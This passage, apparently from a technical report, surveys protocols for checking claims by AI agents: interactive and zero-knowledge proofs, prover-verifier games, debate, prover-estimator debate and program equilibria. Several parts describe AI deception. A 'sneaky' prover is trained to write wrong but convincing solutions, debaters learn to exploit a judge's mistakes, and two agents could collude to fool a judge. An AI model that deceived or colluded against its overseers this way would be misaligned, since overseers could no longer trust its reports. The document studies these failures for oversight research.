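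The definition has to hold for every verifier, including one that breaks the rules, and the graph conversation doesn't meet it. A dishonest buyer's agent could send a third plan, perhaps a competitor's, and learn from the answer which of the two original plans it matches. The usual fix is to make the verifier prove that it produced the plan it sends by shuffling one of those two itself.

There is a simple zero-knowledge proof of the opposite claim, that two plans A and B are the same. Suppose the supplier's agent knows a renumbering that turns A into B and wants to keep it secret. In each round it shuffles A at random and sends the result. The buyer's agent flips a coin to decide whether to ask for the renumbering that turns the shuffled plan into A or the one that turns it into B. An honest supplier can answer both questions, and each answer alone is a random renumbering. If A and B differ,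 the shuffled plan matches at most one of them, so a liar fails at least half the time. A simulator can fake the conversation by choosing the question first and then shuffling the corresponding plan.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every claim with a short written proof has a zero-knowledge proof. A supplier could use one to prove a fact about confidential records without handing them over. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that zero-knowledge protocols could stop a customer from copying a model by collecting its answers.

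### How much a conversation can prove

A verifier that only reads a written proof can check claims in the class NP, which are those with a proof short enough to read. Shamir (1992) proved that interactive proofs cover a much larger class, PSPACE, a result written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, where a full written analysis would have to cover an enormous number of positions.

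The method behind the result turns a claim about a huge number of cases into a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable that is supposed to summarise the sum. If the claimed total is false, the summary must also be false to add up to it. The verifier then picks a random point and asks the prover to justify the summary's value there. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier picks from a million points, a false summary gives the true value with a probability of at most three in a million. Otherwise, the prover has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum. After enough rounds, the verifier can calculate what remains.

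A verifier must make random choices and tolerate a small chance of being fooled to check claims beyond NP. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a proof system that never accepts a false claim can handle nothing beyond NP, and that this limit always applies when the verifier makes no random choices.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest prover can do its part in practice. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, no real agent could find the answers, although soundness would still protect the verifier. Protocols that keep the honest prover's work manageable are the basis for proofs that a program ran correctly.

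Several provers that cannot talk to each other can prove even more, because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. They can prove any claim in the class NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. The guarantee holds even if the provers agree on a story beforehand, so two copies of the same model could serve as provers. It would fail if they could secretly communicate during the questioning.

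### Paying the prover to be honest

Azar and Micali (2012) proposed rational proofs, in which the verifier pays the prover in a way that makes the truth its most profitable answer. Suppose the supplier's agent has run the defect-prediction program on a million sensor readings and reports that it flagged a fraction q of them. The buyer's agent picks one reading at random and runs the program on it. It sets x to 1 if the program flags the reading and to 0 if not, and pays 1 − (x − q)². If the true fraction is f, the average payment is

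1 − f(1 − f) − (f − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = f. An honest report therefore earns the most on average, and the buyer has run the program only once.

But a lie may cost the supplier very little. If the program flagged 2% of readings and the supplier's agent reports 1%, its average payment drops by 0.0001. A supplier that gains more than that from hiding defects will lie. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) calls a protocol's robustness to this its "utility gap". A gap of u means that a wrong answer costs the prover 1/u in expected payment. The buyer can raise the payment to make lying more expensive, but it has to know roughly what the supplier stands to gain. An interactive proof doesn't depend on the prover's motives in this way.

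Chen and colleagues use a second prover to make lies easier to catch. In their example, a buyer wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The first prover gets $1 for saying no. If it says yes, it has to supply a colouring, which the buyer doesn't read. The second prover gets $1 for confirming the colouring. If it objects, it has to name a line whose ends have the same colour, and the buyer looks up just those two points. The second prover gets $2 if the objection is right and nothing if it is wrong. The first prover gets $2 for saying yes unless the second correctly objects, in which case it gets nothing.

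The second prover earns the most by confirming valid colourings and exposing invalid ones. The first prover knows this, so it supplies a colouring only if it has a valid one. This assumes that each prover maximises only its own payment. If no valid colouring exists, the first prover earns $1 by being honest, and the second is never asked. If the first instead supplies an invalid colouring and the second confirms it, they earn $3 in total. Two agents that could make a binding agreement to share the money would therefore cheat.

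### Training a verifier against a prover

Mathematicians worked out which questions to ask in each of these protocols, but nobody has done this for most claims that agents will make, such as that a piece of software does what its description says. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks could learn a protocol instead. They rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that was correct. Both networks are therefore rewarded for a yes when the correct answer is yes, but their rewards conflict when it is no.

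In their example, a verifier has to detect a blue plus sign in an image. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejects it.

Whether training leads to such a protocol depends on whether the prover or the verifier chooses its strategy first. Suppose the prover goes first, and half the claims are true. If its messages are informative, the verifier will learn to use them, and might then assign a probability of 0.99 to true claims and 0.01 to false ones. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which averages about 2.3. If the prover sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can only assign 0.5 to every claim, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore chooses to send uninformative messages,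 an outcome Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can simply always give that question's answer, and it learns nothing about checking. If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

For the game between prover and verifier to work, the verifier must commit to a checking rule before it sees the question, and the prover must then adapt to that rule. If the rule is sound and complete, the prover can gain only by sending valid proofs of true claims. Anil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the equilibria of this game are exactly the sound and complete protocols. In practice, developers can approximate this game by letting the prover adapt thoroughly to each version of the verifier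 before they update the verifier. In experiments on two algorithmic tasks, verifiers trained this way withstood messages that the researchers had optimised directly to convince them, while verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI appear to have been the first to train language models this way, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They had a prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They told it to be helpful in half the cases, rewarding solutions that were correct and convincing, and "sneaky" in the other half, rewarding solutions that were wrong but convincing. A much smaller model, typically with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, learned to score solutions from earlier rounds, and the prover then trained against it.

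Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that the verifier missed. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack within a limit of 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round four. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, a buyer's agent that runs on the same model as the supplier's agent may be a poor checker.

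Training also affected how well people could check the solutions. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. Training the prover only for correctness made its solutions so strange that the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. Training it against the small verifier avoided this, and the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions. The final prover was about as easy to check as the untrained model and much more accurate, but it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

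The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method therefore produces a more deceptive prover along with a better checker, and a developer has to keep that prover out of use. Training also requires problems with known answers, which a buyer will often lack.

### Neural interactive proofs

Kirchner and colleagues used a game in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this game leaves out most of what makes interactive proofs powerful, and they compare it with protocols that let the verifier ask questions.

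| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Claims it can prove in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message (Anil and colleagues) | One | One, then a decision | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful, one hostile | One, then a decision | MA (like NP, but the verifier may use randomness) |
| Debate | Two rivals | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two that cannot talk to each other | Many | NEXP |

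They also designed zero-knowledge versions of the last two, which add a second verifier that tries to extract information and a simulator that tries to imitate the conversation. The right-hand column describes ideal players whose provers have unlimited computing power, and trained networks may perform far worse.

The theorem of Anil and colleagues assumed that a verifier with no errors at all exists. Hammond and Adam-Day constructed a small game to show what can go wrong without that assumption. The input is a number from 0 to 3, and the claim is that it is odd. The prover has three strategies:

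- send 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones
- do the same, but send 2 for the number 2
- send the number itself.

The verifier uses a rule that accepts the messages 1 and 2 with probability 5/8, and a rule that accepts 0 and 1 with probability 3/8. Both rules accept 1, so a prover with the first strategy gets every true claim accepted. None of the strategies gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, which a prover reaches by sending 2 for the number 2. The errors add up to 5/8, which is below 1, so this is a valid proof system. However, this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because a prover that maximizes acceptance would switch to the second strategy. The switch does no harm here, since the error bound already allowed for it, but it shows that training can move away from a valid protocol.

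Hammond and Adam-Day also argue that an equilibrium of the one-message game may fail to be a valid proof. Their example, as printed, does not establish this, because the prover in the equilibrium they describe sends 3 for the number 3 but would do better to send 1, which all of the verifier's rules accept. The worry still seems reasonable. A valid proof has to work for every input, but the verifier in this game minimises an average loss. If 99% of inputs are of one kind, it may accept large errors on the other 1% in return for a small gain on the rest.

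Their own protocol therefore replaces the average with the worst case. The verifier's loss is its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false one. For this game, they prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first. Such an equilibrium is hard to find because nobody can test a neural network on every input. They propose methods for getting closer to one, but leave some of them out of their experiments.

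The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, half of them isomorphic. The prover argued that the two graphs were isomorphic. The researchers gave the verifier a smaller network than the prover's, and chose the pairs so that the verifier could not reach full accuracy alone. With the question-and-answer protocol, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement.

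That gap reflects the task more than the protocols, as Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge. The verifier can do well with a simple method, which is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. A verifier that cannot send messages cannot use this method, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. More generally, the prover helped most where the verifier could not have solved the task by itself.

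The second experiment is closer to what a buyer's agent might face. The researchers took 4,877 programming problems with correct Python solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into a copy of each solution. The median change was seven characters, and every altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o, as prover, tried to convince GPT-4o-mini, as verifier, that a program was correct, even when it had a bug. Each message was limited to 150 words. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it had succeeded.

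Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone. The two question-and-answer protocols, one with a single prover and the other with two, did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. The two-prover version had the fewest of these.

Part of this advantage came from how the researchers trained the other verifiers. The lone verifier and the debate verifier rejected too many programs from the start, and because the researchers trained them only on correct verdicts, both learned to reject even more. In debates, one prover only had to point to a single bug, while its opponent had to defend the whole program. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, and debate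 did particularly well on the ten-run test. The experiment therefore supports letting a verifier ask questions, but gives little reason to prefer one protocol over another. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger prover might help the verifier more or mislead it more.

### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains only the prover. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm that a person has written and proved sound, so the prover cannot exploit the blind spots that a neural network verifier might have.

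One test of the idea used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model outputs 6 for 84 and 30. It can prove this with the numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No proof of a wrong answer would pass. An answer of 12 would fail because 12 does not divide 30, and an answer of 3 would fail because no pair of integers would make the sum equal 3.

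A small model with 6.3 million parameters learned to answer correctly for 99.8% of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, but without proofs. When the researchers also trained it on examples of accepted proofs, it answered 98.8% correctly but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, raised the share of proven answers to about 78% but took four million iterations. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised that share to 96% after only 100,000 iterations.

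A supplier's agent may therefore have the right answer and still be unable to prove it. A buyer that required proof would never have accepted a wrong answer from the first self-proving model, but it would have rejected more than a third of the model's answers, and nearly all of those were correct.

*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) separates two guarantees. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, while the model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average, over inputs like those it was trained on. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier still won't accept false proofs.

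Amit and colleagues regard the now common practice of training language models on automatically checkable rewards as an implementation of their reinforcement-learning method. But users of a model trained this way get the method's guarantee only if the model sends a proof with each answer and they run the checker themselves. Each kind of question also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model.

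### Vague claims and fallible checkers

All these guarantees require a precise claim. "The parts are good" can't be proved because it has no exact meaning. Even a precise claim about the physical parts can't be proved, since the verifier sees only messages. The supplier's agent could prove that a certain program predicts no defects when run on a certain file of sensor readings, but not that the readings are real.

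Even a claim about software loses some of its meaning when a person makes it precise. In the code experiment, a program counted as correct if it passed the tests, but the tests may have missed some bugs. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note a similar problem with systems that translate an informal argument for a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs exactly: the formal theorem may not match the original claim. A buyer's agent therefore has to check the wording of the claim before checking the proof, and an adversarial supplier will want to choose that wording.

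Another weakness of a learned verifier is that repeating a check may not help. In the graph conversation, each round uses a fresh coin, so the chances of a false claim passing each of the 20 rounds multiply. But a neural network that misjudges a particular argument will probably misjudge it again. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad arguments in a test, a supplier that can try thousands of arguments on its own copy of the network has a good chance of finding one it accepts. Kirchner and colleagues measured how much effort their attacks took, but say they had no simple way to test against every possible sneaky prover.

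Language models still make many mistakes when they check proofs, even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 92% of Gemini-written proofs but only 81% of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's. Newer models may do better.

Verdicts also vary from one reading to the next. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two open models grade the same proofs up to seven times, and the share of unanimous verdicts slowly fell as the number of readings grew. Some fall is inevitable, but any inconsistency helps a supplier that can resubmit a bad proof until it passes. The buyer's agent should therefore limit the number of attempts or count every verdict.

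Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to account for mistakes by the checker. A person questions a language model about a claim and checks its answers one at a time, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

Suppose that each check catches a false claim half the time and that the person misjudges one check in fifty. If the person rejects a claim after any failed check, they need seven checks to get the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, but a true claim then passes only 87% of the time. With 20 checks, it passes 67% of the time. Accepting any claim that passes at least 18 of 20 checks works better, because a true claim then succeeds about 99% of the time and a false one about once in 5,000. This calculation assumes that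 the mistakes are independent, but a hostile prover would try to cause mistakes by making its answers confusing.

The checks must also be likely to expose a flaw. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 200 requirements, a random check has only a 1/200 chance of finding the conflict. The organiser would do better to check all 200 in turn than to keep picking at random. The polynomial method avoids this problem because a single false value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so one random point is likely to reveal it. Ordinary arguments lack this property, so a random check can miss a single bad step among hundreds of good ones.

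Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The questioning model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other was told to defend. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

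## Setting rival agents against each other before a judge

A random check tends to miss a single bad step. A competing supplier would gain if the buyer found that step, so its agent has a reason to look for it and point it out. Adversarial courts rely on the same idea. Economists have studied when a decision-maker learns more from two interested parties than from one, and computer scientists have designed protocols in which AI agents argue against each other before a weaker judge.

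### When competition brings out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The senders in its model provide verifiable evidence, like the supplier with the laboratory grade from 1 to 5. The buyer in that example was safe because it treated silence as bad news. But if the buyer's agent naively assumes that a batch without a report is average and pays 3 for it, the supplier will show a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2. The buyer will then overpay for the worst batches.

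Suppose a rival also has a copy of the report and gains whenever the buyer's estimate falls. The rival will publish the report if it shows a 1 or a 2, and the supplier will publish it if it shows a 4 or a 5. If it shows a 3, both stay silent, and the buyer assumes a 3 anyway. The buyer therefore pays the right price for every batch without having to be suspicious.

This works because the two senders want opposite things. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or remove the receiver's need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the senders' interests are opposed enough. Without such opposition, competition is not generally enough to protect a naive receiver. For example, two suppliers that buy steel from the same mill would both want to hide a fault in the steel. A sophisticated and well-informed receiver may not need competition.

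Competition can even reduce what the receiver learns. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies. Each drug works for a given patient with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half the patients always buy the drug that seems more likely to work. The other half buy it only if its probability of working is above 0.5. Each company can stay silent or let every patient find out whether its drug works for them. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

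| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only one company reveals its information, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Of the other 80%, those who always buy something buy from its competitor, which sells to 40% of patients. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent, although both would sell more if both revealed their information. If they colluded to maximise joint sales, they would tell patients everything.

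The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each then wants to reveal its competitor's results, and patients can learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others do, can produce alone any more informative outcome that the senders could reach together. They proved that a setting has this property if and only if competition never reveals strictly less than collusion, whatever the senders want. A buyer can bring its market closer to this condition by giving each supplier samples of the other's parts to test.

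The theorem also assumes that tests are free, that everyone sees the results, that the senders choose their tests at the same time and without private information, and that no sender can drown out another. If tests are expensive, each sender may leave the testing to the other. If senders act in turn, one may stay quiet to avoid provoking a reply. Still, Wu and Ye's experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two people who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did. Language-model agents can produce thousands of pages cheaply, so the assumption that no sender can drown out another looks the most doubtful for them. A buyer's agent should therefore limit how much each side may submit.

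### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a protocol in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than either agent, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. They wanted to use such debates to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Their central hypothesis was that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

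A debate can save the judge work when the agents disagree about a long calculation. Suppose the supplier's agent adds up 1,048,576 sensor readings and makes a mistake at reading 700,000. A rival's agent has done the same sum and got a different total, and the judge has no time to redo it. The judge asks both agents for their running totals after the first 524,288 readings. These match, so the mistake must be in the second half. After 786,432 readings the totals differ, so the mistake lies between those two points. Each question halves the stretch in dispute, and after 20 questions only one reading is left. The agents agree on the total just before it and disagree on the total just after it, so the judge can settle the dispute by looking up that reading and doing one addition.

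A random check of one addition would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake. The supplier's agent could lie about a running total, but this would only move the dispute to a different step. If the supplier's total is right and the rival is lying, an honest supplier's agent can defend every running total, and the search ends at an addition that the judge finds correct.

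The judge must be able to trust the reading it looks up. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. The halving method also requires a calculation that gives the same result every time, because otherwise the two agents could honestly get different totals.

In theory, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, as can an interactive proof with one prover. Irving and colleagues proved this by treating a debate as a game in which a claim is true if the first agent can make a statement such that, whatever the second agent replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the judge can see who is right. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the judge doesn't need to make random choices, because the rival chooses which part of the argument to check.

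Most questions don't divide into parts as neatly as a sum does. In an example from the paper, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not the other points about beaches or weather. For this to work, an agent must lose if the other refutes any one of its points. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this rule unintuitive and that it is harder to apply when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence.

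Their only formal experiment used handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it chose the honest agent's digit for 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, which made the liar's task harder than it would be in ordinary conversation. Still, the experiment supports making each agent commit to a definite claim before the argument starts.

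### Flaws that neither side can find

In the sum, the rival could find the wrong step because it had done the calculation itself. But a dishonest agent can sometimes build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions, and Barnes (2020) reported that such obfuscated arguments arose in practice.

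*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number N that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest agent says that N is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The rival knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor N to say which. If it guesses, the dishonest agent divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the rival has to guess again. If exactly one claim in ten is false each time, the rival's chance of guessing right in all of the first five rounds is one in 100,000.

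The judge can't solve this by believing a rival that says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest rival could say the same about a sound argument. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by having the agents write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. The judge then needs to check only a few steps, but writing everything out can take far more work than debating one part.

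In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and its rival, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check. The prover's score rises by the size of the estimator's error if the prover got the direction right, and falls by that amount if it got the direction wrong. Before the final check, the error comes from comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with its later probabilities for the parts of that claim.

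Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a probability of 0.9. If the judge then checks one subclaim and the prover has said that 0.9 is too low, the prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

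The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator didn't have to find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed minimum on average, however powerful the estimator, if the prover can answer all of its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A chain of ten steps that all have to be true has ρ = 10.

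Soundness needs neither condition. For any dishonest prover, an estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average payoff low. A buyer can therefore use the protocol without knowing whether an argument is stable, but will reject true claims that provers can support only with unstable arguments. Mathematical proofs may often be unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a program that checks formal proofs.

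The guarantee has practical limits. It applies to average payoffs over many questions, so the judge can be wrong about any particular one. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

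### Debate in experiments

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Researchers typically assign the adviser a wrong answer half the time.

Debate did well in early experiments where the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a text hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies with a single adviser. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in the consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. When single advisers were stronger, however, judges agreed with them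 more often and became less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

Debate helped less when the judge could see the evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task, including mathematics and coding. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than when working alone. Some of debate's success with hidden texts may therefore come from debaters supplying useful quotations. Such quotations would still help a buyer's agent, because suppliers often have documents it can't see, but only if the agent can check that the quotations are genuine.

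More recent work has looked for the conditions under which debate helps when the judge can see the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer before the judge decided. In the comparison without a critic, the first model defended its own answer, so it was not forced to lie.

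Elasky and colleagues scored how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Adding the critic raised this score by 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and by 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. On the programming problems, the score rose by 7.3 or 14.0 points for one pair of Qwen models, depending on the prompt. It did not change significantly for a smaller Qwen pair or for two of OpenAI's open models.

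The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge took the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and did less checking. Five pairs are too few to show a general rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal did not measurably improve the results, so a buyer's agent might get most of the benefit by asking a competent rival for one specific objection and checking it.

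People may benefit more than models from debate on unfamiliar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after the exchange. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

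| Judge | Alone, then after debate | Alone, then after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | not tested |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, and so were the losses for Gemma after debate and for Claude Sonnet 4 after consultancy. The large models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. The people had more to learn, because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. But the debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so chance may explain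 part of its improvement, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In another set of trials, the researchers told the model judges what to believe about each topic. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges, accuracy after a debate fell from 13% to 8% for those with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% for those with a true belief. A single adviser instead raised accuracy from 11% to 21% for judges with a false belief and lowered it from 92% to 75% for those with a true belief. One possible reason is that a debate always gives the judge an argument for what it already believes. However, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief from 4% to 20%.

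Combining several judges helped people but not models. With people's verdicts pooled and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Requiring panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

A judge's accuracy doesn't fully capture how a protocol affects the senders. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that developers who train agents with these protocols should measure how much more an agent gains from honesty than from deception. This measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy in a simultaneous debate but not in a consultancy, so comparing the two protocols by accuracy can mislead. Debate also scored higher than consultancy on this measure.

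Carro and colleagues cite two studies of training models to debate. In Wells and colleagues (2026), training with a weaker model as judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to game their reward than models trained with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

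All of these protocols need the two agents to remain opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge. Two suppliers' agents could do this by agreeing to share the profit from a bad batch, and two copies of one model might do so without any payment. AISI lists as an open question how independent the agents must be for such protocols to work.

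## Reading another agent's code and binding its future actions

The supplier's agent has promised to run the defect-prediction program on every later batch. A rival can't show that the promise is false by pointing to a wrong step, because the promised runs haven't happened yet. But an AI agent's future behaviour depends on software that already exists, and the buyer's agent may be able to examine that software before the deal.

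The buyer's agent could send the other agent test inputs and watch the outputs, but this proves nothing about inputs it did not try. It could read the other agent's code, which in principle covers every input but may be hard to interpret. It could also run a copy of the other agent in the situation that matters. It then doesn't need to interpret the code, but it has to trust that the original will behave like the copy.

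### Programs that read each other

Suppose the supplier can run the full program or take a shortcut, and the buyer can send back data on which parts failed in use or keep the data to itself. Contributing lowers a side's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If neither side contributes, each gets 1, and if both do, each gets 2. A side that holds back while the other contributes gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is better for each side whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 although both would prefer 2. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma. They call contributing "cooperating" and holding back "defecting".

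Tennenholtz (2004) let each side submit a program that reads the other side's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither side can gain by submitting a different program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two programs that make cooperation an equilibrium. One cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. The other, from Oesterheld (2019), cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program to see how that program would act towards it, and copies that action. The table gives each row program's payoff against each column program, with ε at 5%.

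| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-checker | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Copy-checker | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Simulator | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 |

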